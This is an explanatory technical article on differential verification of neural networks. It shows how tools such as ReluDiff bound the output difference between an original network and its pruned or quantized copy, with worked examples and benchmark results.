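# Differential verification of neural networks: proving how far two similar networks can disagree

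## Two similar networks and the bound to be proved

Differential verification is a method for proving that two similar neural networks give nearly the same output for every input in a chosen region, including inputs that nobody has tried. Usually one network is a modified copy of the other. After training and checking a network, a team may prune it (set some of its weights to zero), quantize it (round the weights to fewer bits) or retrain it on new data before putting it to use. The new version may be smaller or faster, but the team checked only the old one, so it needs to know how far the two can differ.

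The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers test or verify each new version of a program against the previous one. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) applied it to neural networks in *ReluDiff*, with the original network as the reference.

The two versions are usually compared by their accuracy on a test set, but two networks can be equally accurate and still be right about different questions. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much their correct answers can differ. If both networks have accuracy α, the share of questions that both get right can lie anywhere between max(0, 2α − 1) and α. At 60% accuracy, that range is 20% to 60%. If the share is only 20%, the modified network gets two thirds of the original's correct answers wrong and correctly answers an equal number of questions that the original got wrong.

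Real compressed models show the same effect to a lesser degree. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, applied six quantization schemes to large language models and tested them on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, had found a similar effect in pruned networks, whose overall accuracy stayed about the same while their behaviour changed considerably on a narrow subset of the data.

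Counting changed answers is better than comparing accuracy, but the count depends heavily on which inputs are tested. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) reports that rounding the weights of a 421-million-parameter decision model to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on test items of the kind used in its training, and 21.4% on 800 questions from public benchmarks. This model is far larger than the networks in the standard differential verification benchmarks, the biggest of which has 4,096 hidden neurons. But for networks of any size, a test set can cover only finitely many of the infinitely many points in a region.

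### ε-equivalence

The networks in question are mostly feed-forward ReLU networks. Such a network passes its input through a series of layers. Layer i takes the vector x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ from the layer before, forms weighted sums of its entries, adds constants, and replaces every negative result by zero:

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾,  x⁽ⁱ⁾ = max(0, z⁽ⁱ⁾).

W⁽ⁱ⁾ is the layer's weight matrix and b⁽ⁱ⁾ is its vector of constants, or biases. The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Each entry of the layer's output vector is one neuron. The last layer normally omits the ReLU, so the network's outputs can be negative.

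Call the original network f and the modified one f'. Both have the same number of layers and the same number of neurons in each layer, so every neuron in f has a counterpart at the same position in f', and the two are called paired neurons. Pruning also fits this setup. As Paulsen and Wang (2020) point out in *NeuroDiff*, removing a connection amounts to setting its weight to zero, and removing a neuron amounts to setting all its incoming weights to zero.

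The input region X is the set of inputs that the proof has to cover. Usually it is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, such as an aircraft speed between 0 and 500 miles per hour. The two networks are ε-equivalent on X if

|f'(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in X.

For networks with several outputs, *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) replaces the absolute value with a norm of the vector of differences. With the maximum norm, the two networks must agree to within ε on every output.

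The definition compares f' only with f, so if f gives a bad answer somewhere in X, an ε-equivalent f' will give nearly the same bad answer there. A proof of ε-equivalence extends whatever people have established about f to f', with a margin of ε.

The definition is also demanding, because one bad input anywhere in the region violates it. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) consider this too strict for many uses, because a developer may have to discard an efficient compressed network over a deviation that would almost never occur. They propose certifying a large fraction of the region instead. Paulsen and Wang have in mind safety-critical systems, where the strict definition is natural because a single failure can be catastrophic. The right choice depends on the application and on whether an adversary can choose the input, since an adversary could deliberately pick one of the rare bad inputs.

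Teuber and colleagues note that deciding ε-equivalence exactly is coNP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, by running both networks on that input, but no known algorithm can efficiently rule out violations for every pair of networks. Practical tools therefore use bounds that can be computed quickly and are somewhat too wide, but may still be narrow enough to prove ε-equivalence.

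### Intervals, symbols and the trouble with ReLU

The cheapest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which does ordinary arithmetic on ranges. To add two ranges, add their lower ends and their upper ends. To subtract, assume the worst on both sides:

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].

So [2, 3] − [0, 1] = [1, 3]. A tool can start from the input box and compute ranges layer by layer until it reaches the network's output. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) used this method in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* to build ReluVal, a verifier that checks one network at a time.

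A bound is sound if it contains every value that can occur. For 2x − x with x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2], which is sound because it contains the true range, [0, 1]. The interval [0, 0.9] would be unsound because it misses the value at x = 1. A sound bound that is wider than necessary is called an over-approximation. It never leads to a false proof, though it can easily be too wide to prove anything. If the computed range extends beyond ε, the networks may differ too much, or the arithmetic may have been too crude to show that they don't.

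Separate bounding, which bounds each network alone and then subtracts the ranges, greatly overestimates the difference between two similar networks. Paulsen and colleagues give a minimal example with f(x) = 2.1x, its rounded version f'(x) = 2x, and x in [−1, 1]. The ranges of f and f' are [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], and subtracting them gives [−4.1, 4.1]. The actual difference, f'(x) − f(x) = −0.1x, stays within [−0.1, 0.1], so the computed interval is 41 times too wide. A difference of 4.1 would require f' to receive x = 1 while f receives x = −1, but separate bounding does not account for the fact that both always receive the same x.

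A symbolic bound fully solves the problem in this example. Instead of two numbers, the tool stores an expression in the inputs for each network, here 2.1x and 2x. Subtracting the first from the second leaves −0.1x. The tool replaces this expression with its smallest and largest values on the region only at the end, in a step called concretization, which gives [−0.1, 0.1].

These symbolic expressions work as long as every operation is linear, but a ReLU is linear only on either side of zero. If x lies in [0.5, 1], then 2.1x is positive and the ReLU passes it on unchanged. If x lies in [−1, −0.5], the ReLU returns 0. In both cases the neuron is stable and the symbolic bound remains exact. If x lies in [−1, 1], however, 2.1x can have either sign, so the neuron is unstable and no single linear expression describes its output over the whole region.

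ReluVal concretizes at this point, replacing max(0, 2.1x) with the range [0, 2.1], which is sound but no longer depends on x. If f and f' from the example each end in a ReLU, the same step turns max(0, 2x) into [0, 2], and the computed difference becomes [0, 2] − [0, 2.1] = [−2.1, 2]. The true difference is 0 for negative x and −0.1x for positive x, so it lies in [−0.1, 0]. One unstable neuron in each network has brought back about half of the original error. In a real network, the following layers multiply such errors by their weights and add them up, and Paulsen and colleagues note that the errors sometimes grow exponentially.

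More refined verifiers bound the ReLU between slanted lines, which keeps part of the dependence on x. DeepPoly, another verifier for single networks, does this and has smaller errors, but when it is used to compare two networks, errors still arise separately in each.

### The combined network

The two networks need not be bounded separately. One can build a combined network that contains f and f' side by side, feeds the same input to both, and subtracts one output from the other in the last layer. An ordinary verifier can analyse the result like any other network, and because there is only one set of input symbols, the constraint that both halves receive the same x is built in.

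In theory this is enough, because a complete verifier eventually settles every question of this kind. In practice, the two halves run in parallel and meet only at the last layer. By then the verifier has approximated the unstable neurons in each half separately, and those approximations have removed many of the shared terms that the subtraction should have cancelled.

Paulsen and colleagues illustrate this on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons, whose weights they round to whole numbers. Over the region x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5], bounding the networks separately with ReluVal gives an interval about 48.7 wide for the output difference. Using the combined network only narrows this to about 40.5. Their tool, ReluDiff, tracks the difference between paired neurons from the first layer on and gets an interval about 7.3 wide in a single pass.

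A harsher test is to compare a network with itself. The difference is then zero for every input, and a useful method should be able to prove this easily. Paulsen and colleagues built combined networks in which f and f' were the same network and tested whether each tool could prove that the difference was near zero. DeepPoly could not, however long it ran, because it is not a complete method. ReluVal, which keeps dividing the input region into smaller pieces, timed out after several hours. ReluDiff finished the proof in less than a second.

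A small network used by Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, makes it possible to follow the failure by hand. It has two inputs, each in [0, 1], and two hidden neurons that compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂). The output is their sum. Now put two copies side by side:

- The first neuron's input lies in [0, 2], so the neuron is stable. Both copies carry the expression x₁ + x₂, and the subtraction cancels it.
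- The second neuron's input lies in [−1, 1], so the neuron is unstable. Concretization gives [0, 1] in each copy, and [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

The verifier cannot rule out a difference of 1 between a network and itself. If it had kept a difference bound for each pair of corresponding neurons, it would have computed a difference of exactly 0 between the two inputs to the ReLU. Equal inputs give equal outputs, so the difference after the ReLU lies in [0, 0] even though the neuron is still unstable.

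Comparing a network with itself is the best possible case for a method that tracks differences, and a proof that the two are equal has no practical use. The test is better evidence of where the error comes from than of how large the gain will be on two networks that differ. The two verifiers that did worse date from 2018 and 2019, and general verifiers have improved since.

### The standard benchmarks

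For a fairer comparison Paulsen and colleagues assembled 49 networks from three applications, and much of the later work has reused them.

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The benchmark consists of 45 small networks that take the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and score five actions: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system advises the action with the lowest score. Because the networks have only five inputs, it is practical to divide the input region into smaller pieces. The regions come from earlier verification work on the same networks.

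MNIST is a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. A network receives 784 brightness values between 0 and 255 and returns ten scores, one per digit. HAR, for human activity recognition, uses 561 statistics computed from a smartphone's motion sensors to tell apart six activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. For both, Paulsen and colleagues made regions by taking a test example and letting its inputs vary around their recorded values. For MNIST they also made regions in which three randomly chosen pixels could take any value and the rest stayed fixed.

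| Benchmark | Networks | Hidden neurons in each | Variation around a test example | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 | 300 (6 layers of 50) | regions from earlier work | 0.05 |
| MNIST | 3 | 300, 1,024 and 4,096 | ±3 grey levels on every pixel, or 3 pixels free | 1 |
| HAR | 1 | 500 (1 layer) | ±0.1 on every input | 0.25 |

Together these give 842 verification problems. In each one, f' is f with its weights reduced from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers. This changes the network much less than heavy pruning or retraining would, which suits a method that depends on the two networks being close.

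The ACAS Xu scores range from −0.5 to 0.5, so with ε = 0.05 a score may move by 0.05 in either direction on a scale of length 1. Paulsen and Wang describe this as a variation of up to 10%. They added a stricter version of the benchmark with ε = 0.01, or 2%, which they consider much more useful.

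## Difference bounds through a linear layer

A differential verifier must propagate its difference bounds through each layer's weighted sums and then through its ReLUs. ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff all use an exact formula for the weighted sums.

### Inherited and fresh difference

Take one layer and a particular input x. Let h be the vector of values that the layer receives in f, let h' be the vector that its counterpart receives in f', and let d = h' − h. The original layer computes Wh + b and the modified layer computes W'h' + b', so the results differ by

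W'h' − Wh + (b' − b).

In W'h' both the weights and the incoming values have changed. To separate the two changes, add and subtract W'h, which is what the modified layer would compute from the original network's values:

W'h' − Wh = (W'h' − W'h) + (W'h − Wh) = W'd + (W' − W)h.

The bracket (W'h' − W'h) applies the same weights to different values, and (W'h − Wh) applies different weights to the same values. With the biases included, the identity is

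(W'h' + b') − (Wh + b) = W'd + (W' − W)h + (b' − b).

W'd is the inherited difference, which comes from earlier layers and is multiplied by this layer's new weights. (W' − W)h is the fresh difference, which this layer's weight change creates even if the two networks agreed up to this point. Paulsen and colleagues call these terms the "old quantity" and the "new quantity". The bias difference is a constant, so it shifts the bound without widening it.

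The cancellation is valid only if h and h' are the values on a single input, because ranges do not cancel this way. Paulsen and colleagues write their derivation directly in intervals, so this step is not strictly valid there. Teuber and colleagues prove the identity for individual points and only then substitute the sets that contain them. Both derivations give the same kind of formula, and the resulting bounds are sound.

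One can also add and subtract Wh' instead of W'h, which gives

W'h' − Wh = Wd + (W' − W)h'.

Here the old weights multiply the inherited difference, and the weight change multiplies the modified network's values. VeryDiff uses this version (with the sign reversed, because its paper subtracts the modified network from the original). *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) also uses it, but bounds the sizes of the two terms instead of their ranges. The two versions differ only in which term includes the product (W' − W)d, which is small when both the weight change and the inherited difference are small.

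### Starting from zero

Both networks receive the same input x, so d = 0 before the first layer. Any difference after the first weighted sums therefore comes entirely from differences between the two networks' first-layer parameters.

If the two networks are identical, W' − W and b' − b are zero in every layer, so no layer introduces a difference. The difference bound therefore stays at [0, 0], regardless of the size of the input region or the number of unstable neurons. This is why ReluDiff needed only one forward pass to prove that a network equals itself.

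Bounding the two networks separately gives a computed difference whose width is the sum of the widths of their ranges, no matter how similar the networks are.

The identity also applies when one network receives two slightly different inputs. W' − W is then zero, so only the inherited difference Wd remains, and d starts at the permitted distance between the inputs instead of at zero. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues describe this calculation in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026).

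### The first layer of ReluDiff's example

The small network for which ReluDiff computed an output interval about 7.3 wide illustrates the identity. Its inputs are x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5], and it has no biases. In the first hidden layer, one neuron has weights 1.9 and −2.1, which rounding changes to 2 and −2. The other has weights 1.1 and 1.0, which both become 1.

For the neuron with weights 1.9 and −2.1, the weight changes are 2 − 1.9 = 0.1 and −2 − (−2.1) = 0.1. The inherited difference is zero, so the difference before the ReLU is

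0.1 · [4, 6] + 0.1 · [1, 5] = [0.4, 0.6] + [0.1, 0.5] = [0.5, 1.1].

For the other neuron, the weight changes are −0.1 and 0, and the difference is −0.1 · [4, 6] = [−0.6, −0.4].

Separate bounding gives much wider intervals for the same two neurons:

| | Neuron with weights 1.9, −2.1 | Neuron with weights 1.1, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Range in f | [−2.9, 9.3] | [5.4, 11.6] |
| Range in f' | [−2, 10] | [5, 11] |
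| Separate bounding | [−11.3, 12.9] | [−6.6, 5.6] |
| Difference bound | [0.5, 1.1] | [−0.6, −0.4] |

The separately computed intervals are 24.2 and 12.2 wide. The difference bounds are 0.6 and 0.2 wide, about 40 and 61 times narrower. They also show that rounding raises the first sum and lowers the second for every input in the region.

The factor of 40 follows from the size of the weight changes. Separate bounding counts each weight roughly twice, once in each network, while the fresh difference counts only the change. If no weight changes by more than a fraction r of its value, the difference bound in the first layer is narrower by a factor of about 2/r or more. Rounding 1.9 to 2 changes the weight by about 5%, so the factor is 2/0.05 = 40. In the standard benchmarks, which cut weights from 32 to 16 bits, all but extremely small weights change by less than 0.1%, so the factor is about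 2,000.

Difference bounds help less with pruning. If f' drops a connection with weight w, the weight changes by −w. The fresh difference through that connection is then −wh, which is exactly as wide as the contribution that separate bounding would have counted. The gain on a pruned network therefore comes from the connections that remain. Pruning methods often remove the smallest weights, which helps keep the fresh differences small.

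Symbolic bounds also help when a later layer adds differences together. Here the two expressions are 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ and −0.1x₁. If a later neuron added them with no ReLU in between, the x₁ terms would cancel and leave 0.1x₂, which ranges over [0.1, 0.5]. Adding the intervals [0.5, 1.1] and [−0.6, −0.4] instead gives [−0.1, 0.7], which is twice as wide and doesn't prove that the sum is positive.

Layer-by-layer bounds on the effect of a weight change are older than differential verification. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, needed one to study why trained networks perform well on new data. For a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, and inputs no longer than B, they proved that

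‖f'(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ e · B · (‖W⁽¹⁾‖ · … · ‖W⁽ᴸ⁾‖) · Σᵢ ‖W'⁽ⁱ⁾ − W⁽ⁱ⁾‖ / ‖W⁽ⁱ⁾‖.

Here e is about 2.718, and the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The result assumes that the norm of each layer's weight change is at most 1/L times the norm of that layer's weights. The proof is by induction. Like the difference bounds, it starts from an input difference of zero and works through the layers in order.

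A norm bound takes much less computation, since it reduces each layer to two numbers, but it discards signs and positions. In the first layer of ReluDiff's example, the weight change has norm 0.162 and the longest input has length 7.81, so the vector of differences has length at most 1.26. The longest that occurs is 1.25, so the bound on length is almost exact. For either neuron alone, however, it shows only that the difference lies in [−1.26, 1.26].

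### Why it helps to subtract early

Symbolic bounds on the combined network would work equally well up to this point, because everything so far is linear. The methods begin to differ at the first unstable neuron, which in the example has weights 1.9 and −2.1 and is unstable in both networks.

After the ReLU, ReluVal would replace this neuron's value with [0, 9.3] in f and [0, 10] in f'. ReluDiff computes these ranges too, but it also derives a difference bound of [0, 1.1] (the next section explains how). Now suppose that a neuron in the following layer gives this value a weight of 0.9 in f and 1 in f'. The connection's contribution to the difference is then:

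- With separate bounding, 1 · [0, 10] − 0.9 · [0, 9.3] = [−8.37, 10].
- With the identity, 1 · [0, 1.1] + 0.1 · [0, 9.3] = [0, 2.03].

The true range is [0, 1.63]. The combined network gives the same [−8.37, 10] as separate bounding if the verifier concretizes each copy of the neuron as ReluVal does. (The version of the identity with the old weights gives 0.9 · [0, 1.1] + 0.1 · [0, 10] = [0, 1.99]. Both results are sound, so a tool could compute both and keep the narrower one.)

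Separate bounding multiplies the crude range [0, 9.3] by the full weight, 0.9, and then adds the equally crude range from the other network. The identity multiplies it by the weight change, 0.1, so it adds only 0.93 to the width of the result. For a single connection, the two widths are

- separate bounding: |w'| · width(h') + |w| · width(h)
- identity: |w'| · width(d) + |w' − w| · width(h).

Approximation errors in the individual networks thus enter the bound once, scaled by a small number, instead of twice at full size. The formula replaces two wide ranges with the range of d, so the method helps only while that range stays narrow, which becomes harder as the networks diverge.

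Better approximations of the ReLU do not remove the double counting. In the small network of Athavale and colleagues, the unstable neuron max(0, x₁ − x₂) has input z = x₁ − x₂, which lies in [−1, 1]. The narrowest pair of parallel lines around the ReLU on this interval is z/2 and z/2 + 1/2, so the neuron's value is z/2 + 1/4, plus or minus an error of at most 1/4. Subtracting two identical copies cancels the z/2 + 1/4 terms but not the errors, because the analysis treats the errors as independent. The computed difference is [−0.5, 0.5], half as wide as the [−1, 1] that concretization gives, although the true difference is zero.

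In an example from Paulsen and Wang, subtracting early matters more than approximating ReLU accurately. They round the weights of another small network, with both inputs in [−2, 2], and first bound the original and rounded networks separately with Neurify, a single-network verifier that approximates ReLU with slanted lines and is more accurate than ReluVal. Subtracting the resulting symbolic bounds and concretizing gives [−21.83, 21.12]. ReluDiff uses cruder constant bounds at unstable neurons but subtracts layer by layer, and its interval of about [−3.11, 2.56] is 7.6 times narrower.

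### Why the individual ranges are still necessary

Tracking differences still requires analyzing the individual networks. A weight change of 0.1 creates a difference of 0.1 if the incoming value is 1, but 10 if the value is 100. A tool therefore needs a range for every entry of h to bound (W' − W)h. The tools also compute a range for h', which the identity doesn't require, because the ReLU step depends on which neurons can change sign in each network.

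Three calculations thus run side by side, one for f, one for f' and one for the difference. At each layer, the new difference depends on the incoming values, so VeryDiff updates the difference first and then the calculations for f and f'.

The individual ranges can come from any sound method for bounding a single network. ReluDiff computes them with ReluVal's algorithm, and NeuroDiff uses Neurify's, which is tighter. Tighter ranges narrow the bounds on the fresh difference in proportion to the weight change, so when the weights have barely changed, even crude ranges loosen the bounds only slightly at this step.

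Bounding two networks separately takes two matrix products per layer, one with W and one with W'. Bounding the difference adds two more, W' times the bounds on d and W' − W times the bounds on h, so by this count a forward pass takes about twice as much work. Matrix products account for most of NeuroDiff's running time, according to Paulsen and Wang, so the doubling is noticeable, but the work still grows with network size in the same way as for ordinary interval analysis.

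### What the two networks must have in common

W' − W makes sense only if both matrices have the same shape and their entries correspond, so the method needs networks of equal depth with paired neurons.

Layers of unequal width are easy to pad to the same width. Li and colleagues criticise ReluDiff and NeuroDiff for requiring identical architectures, which rules out networks from which pruning has physically removed neurons. Their tool, SimCert, inserts a dummy neuron with the value zero wherever one is missing, so that the remaining neurons keep their positions. Teuber and colleagues similarly add rows of zeros to the thinner layer. Padding is mathematically equivalent to Paulsen and Wang's suggestion of setting a removed neuron's incoming weights to zero, provided that its bias is also set to zero. The restriction that Li and colleagues describe therefore comes more from how the tools read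 their input than from the method itself.

A neuron missing from f' has value zero there, so its entry in d is −h, the negative of the original neuron's value. This entire difference passes into the next layer.

Unequal depth is a more serious obstacle. One could pad the shorter network with layers that pass their values on unchanged, but the matrices of those layers would not resemble their counterparts in the longer network, so W' − W and the fresh difference would both be large. The identity would still hold, but the bounds would be loose.

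Paired neurons also have to compute similar things. The tools pair neurons by position, which suits quantization and pruning because both leave the surviving neurons in place. In two independently trained networks, neurons at the same position may be unrelated.

The two networks can use different activation functions, because the identity involves only the weighted sums. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) adds new bounds for the activation step to VeryDiff, extending it to pairs where one network uses an ordinary activation function and the other uses a polynomial.

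## ReluDiff: difference bounds through a ReLU

Symbolic bounds pass through the weighted sums without loss, and approximation starts at the ReLU that follows. There, a differential verifier has to turn a bound on the difference between two inputs into a bound on the difference between two outputs. ReluDiff does this by sorting each pair of neurons into one of nine cases. Paulsen and colleagues describe ReluDiff as the first iterative symbolic interval analysis for comparing two networks.

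Take one pair of neurons. Let n be the weighted sum that enters the original neuron's ReLU, n' the sum that enters the modified neuron's ReLU, and d = n' − n. The linear step has already supplied bounds on all three. From here on, z stands for the difference after the ReLU:

z = max(0, n') − max(0, n) = max(0, n + d) − max(0, n).

The two forms are equal, but they lead to very different bounds. With the first, a tool would naturally bound each ReLU separately and subtract, as if n and n' could vary independently. The second keeps the difference between n' and n within the bounds on d. Paulsen and colleagues call the switch from the first form to the second the most important optimization in their forward pass.

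### A ReLU never enlarges a difference

On any particular input, the pair is in one of four states:

- If n and n' are both positive, both ReLUs pass their inputs on, and z = d.
- If neither is positive, both outputs are 0, and z = 0.
- If only n' is positive, z = n' = n + d. Since n is at most 0, z is at most d.
- If only n is positive, z = −n. Since n + d is at most 0, −n is at least d, so z is negative but no lower than d.

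In every state z lies between 0 and d, so

min(0, d) ≤ z ≤ max(0, d).

A ReLU can therefore shrink a difference or remove it, but cannot enlarge it or reverse its sign. This holds for any range of n. For example, if n lies in [−100, 100] and d lies in [−0.1, 0.1], then z also lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Bounding the two ReLUs separately and subtracting gives [0, 100.1] − [0, 100] = [−100, 100.1], which is about a thousand times wider.

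The interval for the difference can still get wider at a ReLU, because it may have to include 0. For instance, if d lies in [0.5, 1.1], z may lie in [0, 1.1]. But the largest possible difference stays at 1.1. Any growth in the largest difference from one layer to the next comes from the weighted sums.

### The nine cases

A verifier works with ranges over the whole input region, so it usually cannot determine which of the four states a pair is in. Instead, it classifies each neuron as on (its input is positive everywhere in the region), off (its input is never positive) or unstable, which gives nine cases for the pair. In the table, lo and hi are the numerical lower and upper limits computed for a quantity.

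| Original neuron | Modified neuron | z | ReluDiff's bound on z | Kind of bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | [0, 0] | exact |
| off | on | n' | the bound on n' | symbolic |
| off | unstable | max(0, n') | [0, hi(n')] | constant |
| on | off | −n | minus the bound on n | symbolic |
| on | on | d | the bound on d | symbolic |
| on | unstable | max(−n, d) | [max(−hi(n), lo(d)), max(−lo(n), hi(d))] | constant |
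| unstable | off | −max(0, n) | [−hi(n), 0] | constant |
| unstable | on | min(n', d) | [min(lo(n'), lo(d)), min(hi(n'), hi(d))] | constant |
| unstable | unstable | any of the four states | depends on the sign of d | constant |

When neither neuron is unstable, the ReLU step adds no error. The bound on z is either zero or an expression ReluDiff already has, and it stays symbolic, though it may include errors from earlier layers. In the other five cases, no single linear expression equals z over the whole region, so ReluDiff concretizes the bound.

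Off/on and on/off pairs should be rare when the networks are close, because the weight changes must move the neuron's input across zero for every network input in the region. Most pairs will be off in both networks, on in both or unstable in both. Pairs with only one unstable neuron arise mainly when one end of a neuron's input range is close to zero, so that a small change moves it across.

### When one neuron is on and the other unstable

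The entries max(−n, d) and min(n', d) in the table take one line each to derive. If the original neuron is on, then max(0, n) = n, and

z = max(0, n + d) − n = max(−n, d).

If the modified neuron is on, then max(0, n') = n'. Writing n as n' − d gives

z = n' − max(0, n' − d) = min(n', d).

Both max(−n, d) and min(n', d) are easy to bound because neither decreases when one of its arguments increases. Substituting the arguments' lower bounds therefore gives a lower bound on z, and substituting their upper bounds gives an upper bound.

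Paulsen and colleagues illustrate the first identity with n in [1, 3] and d in [−4, −2]. The modified neuron's input then lies somewhere in [−3, 1], so it is unstable. Subtracting the ranges of the two outputs gives [0, 1] − [1, 3] = [−3, 0]. The identity gives

[max(−3, −4), max(−1, −2)] = [−3, −1],

which also proves that the modified neuron's output is always lower by at least 1. Their example for the second identity has n' in [1, 3] and d in [2, 4]. Here subtraction gives [0, 3] and the identity gives [1, 3].

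The gain is modest in these examples because the differences are as large as the values, but it is much larger for closer networks. For example, if n lies in [0.05, 3] and d in [−0.1, 0.1], then n' lies in [−0.05, 3.1]. Subtracting the output ranges gives [−3, 3.05], while the identity gives [−0.1, 0.1], which is about 30 times narrower.

Plain subtraction can keep the expression for whichever neuron is on, so its bound still depends partly on the input. The identities, as ReluDiff applies them, lose this dependence because they replace the expression with constants. Paulsen and colleagues say the resulting interval is still "almost always tighter" than the one from subtraction, even when the subtracted bounds are symbolic.

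The published algorithm does not use the difference bound when one neuron is off and the other is unstable, although it could. Suppose the original neuron is off, the computed range of n' is [−5, 0.3], and d is at most 0.1. ReluDiff bounds z by [0, 0.3]. But n' = n + d, and n is never positive, so n' cannot exceed 0.1 and z must lie in [0, 0.1]. The loss of precision is probably minor for similar networks, since n' can rise only slightly above zero, but one extra comparison would avoid it.

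### When both neurons are unstable

If both neurons are unstable, any of the four states may occur somewhere in the region. When d is always positive, the modified neuron's output is never below the original's, and ReluDiff uses

[0, hi(d)].

Otherwise it uses

[max(lo(d), −hi(n)), max(0, hi(d))].

Apart from the extra term, −hi(n), this is the same enclosure between min(0, d) and max(0, d). The extra term is there because the modified neuron's output can be lower than the original's by at most the original's whole output. In an example from Paulsen and colleagues, n lies in [−2, 2] and d in [−3, −1]. The original neuron's output is at most 2, so z cannot fall below −2 even though d can reach −3. The bound is [−2, 0], whereas subtracting the output ranges gives [0, 1] − [0, 2] = [−2, 1].

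The same argument works in the other direction. The modified neuron can exceed the original by no more than its own output, so z is at most hi(n'). The appendix to the ReluDiff paper proves this tighter upper limit, min(hi(d), hi(n')), but the printed algorithm leaves it out and uses hi(d) alone. If d can have either sign, the full bound is

[max(lo(d), −hi(n)), min(hi(d), hi(n'))].

If d is always positive the lower limit becomes 0, and if d is always negative the upper limit does.

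The tighter limit helps only when the difference can be larger than the modified neuron's highest output. For example, if n lies in [−3, 0.5], n' in [−1, 1] and d in [−0.5, 2], the printed algorithm gives [−0.5, 2] and the appendix's version gives [−0.5, 1]. After a light rounding of the weights, d is normally much smaller than n', so the two versions will nearly always agree. They should differ more often after larger changes.

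Each of the nine bounds contains every value that z can take, and the bounds for the weighted sums contain every value those sums can take. Chaining these bounds from the first layer to the last therefore gives a sound bound on the output difference.

### The two-input example, carried to the output

ReluDiff's small example network has x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5]. Its first hidden layer contains two of the nine cases.

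The neuron with weights 1.9 and −2.1 is unstable in both networks. Its input difference is 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which lies in [0.5, 1.1] and is always positive, so ReluDiff bounds the output difference by [0, 1.1]. The output difference reaches both bounds. At x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 5, the weighted sums are −2.9 and −2, so both outputs are 0 and their difference is 0. At x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 5, the sums are 0.9 and 2, so the difference is 1.1.

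The other neuron, with weights 1.1 and 1.0, is on in both networks. Its difference passes through the ReLU unchanged, as the expression −0.1x₁.

The second hidden layer and the output repeat the same two steps, weighted sums and then ReLUs, except that the output has no ReLU. A single pass gives the last row of this table:

| Method | Interval for f' − f | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounding | [−22.93, 25.76] | 48.7 |
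| Combined network | [−19.13, 21.36] | 40.5 |
| ReluDiff | [−0.53, 6.81] | 7.3 |

Paulsen and colleagues print the first two intervals as [−25.76, 22.93] and [−21.36, 19.13], which appear to be bounds on f − f'. Their symbolic bounds for the combined network support this reading. Subtracting the lower bound on f', −x₁ − x₂, from the upper bound on f, −1.1x₁ − x₂ + 19.53, leaves −0.1x₁ + 19.53, whose largest value is 19.13, at x₁ = 4. Reversing the subtraction swaps the ends of each interval and changes their signs without changing its width.

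ReluDiff's interval proves ε-equivalence for ε = 7, while the combined network's interval proves it only for an ε above 21. ReluDiff's interval also shows that rounding the weights can lower the output by at most 0.53. The other two intervals are nearly symmetric around zero, so they don't show whether rounding mainly raises or lowers the output.

### How much ReluDiff proved

The bounds from one forward pass are often too loose to decide whether the property holds. If the bound on the output difference exceeds ε, ReluDiff runs both networks on a fixed number of sample inputs and looks for a violation. If it finds one, it reports that the property is false. If not, it splits the input region in two and starts again on each part. If it runs out of time, it reports "unknown".

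Paulsen and colleagues tested this procedure on the 842 standard benchmark problems, in which f' is f with its weights truncated to 16 bits. They ran ReluVal and DeepPoly on a combined network for each pair. Each problem had a 30-minute limit, and tools that could run in parallel had up to 10 threads. The table shows how many problems each tool proved.

| Benchmark | Problems | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
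|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| MNIST, every pixel ±3, 300 neurons | 100 | 100 | 47 | 34 |
| MNIST, every pixel ±3, 1,024 neurons | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, every pixel ±3, 4,096 neurons | 100 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, 3 pixels free, 300 neurons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST, 3 pixels free, 1,024 neurons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| MNIST, 3 pixels free, 4,096 neurons | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
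| HAR | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 842 | 745 | 413 | 322 |

(The detailed ACAS Xu results add up to 122 for ReluDiff and 68 for ReluVal, one fewer than the printed totals, so 745 and 413 may each be one too high.)

The remaining problems are undetermined: the tool gave up or ran out of time.

A proof is stronger when its tolerance ε is small relative to the range of the network's scores. The MNIST networks' scores typically lie between −10 and 10, so ε = 1 is 5% of that range. The HAR network's scores lie between −20 and 20, so ε = 0.25 is about 0.6% of the range, which makes the 100 HAR proofs fairly strong.

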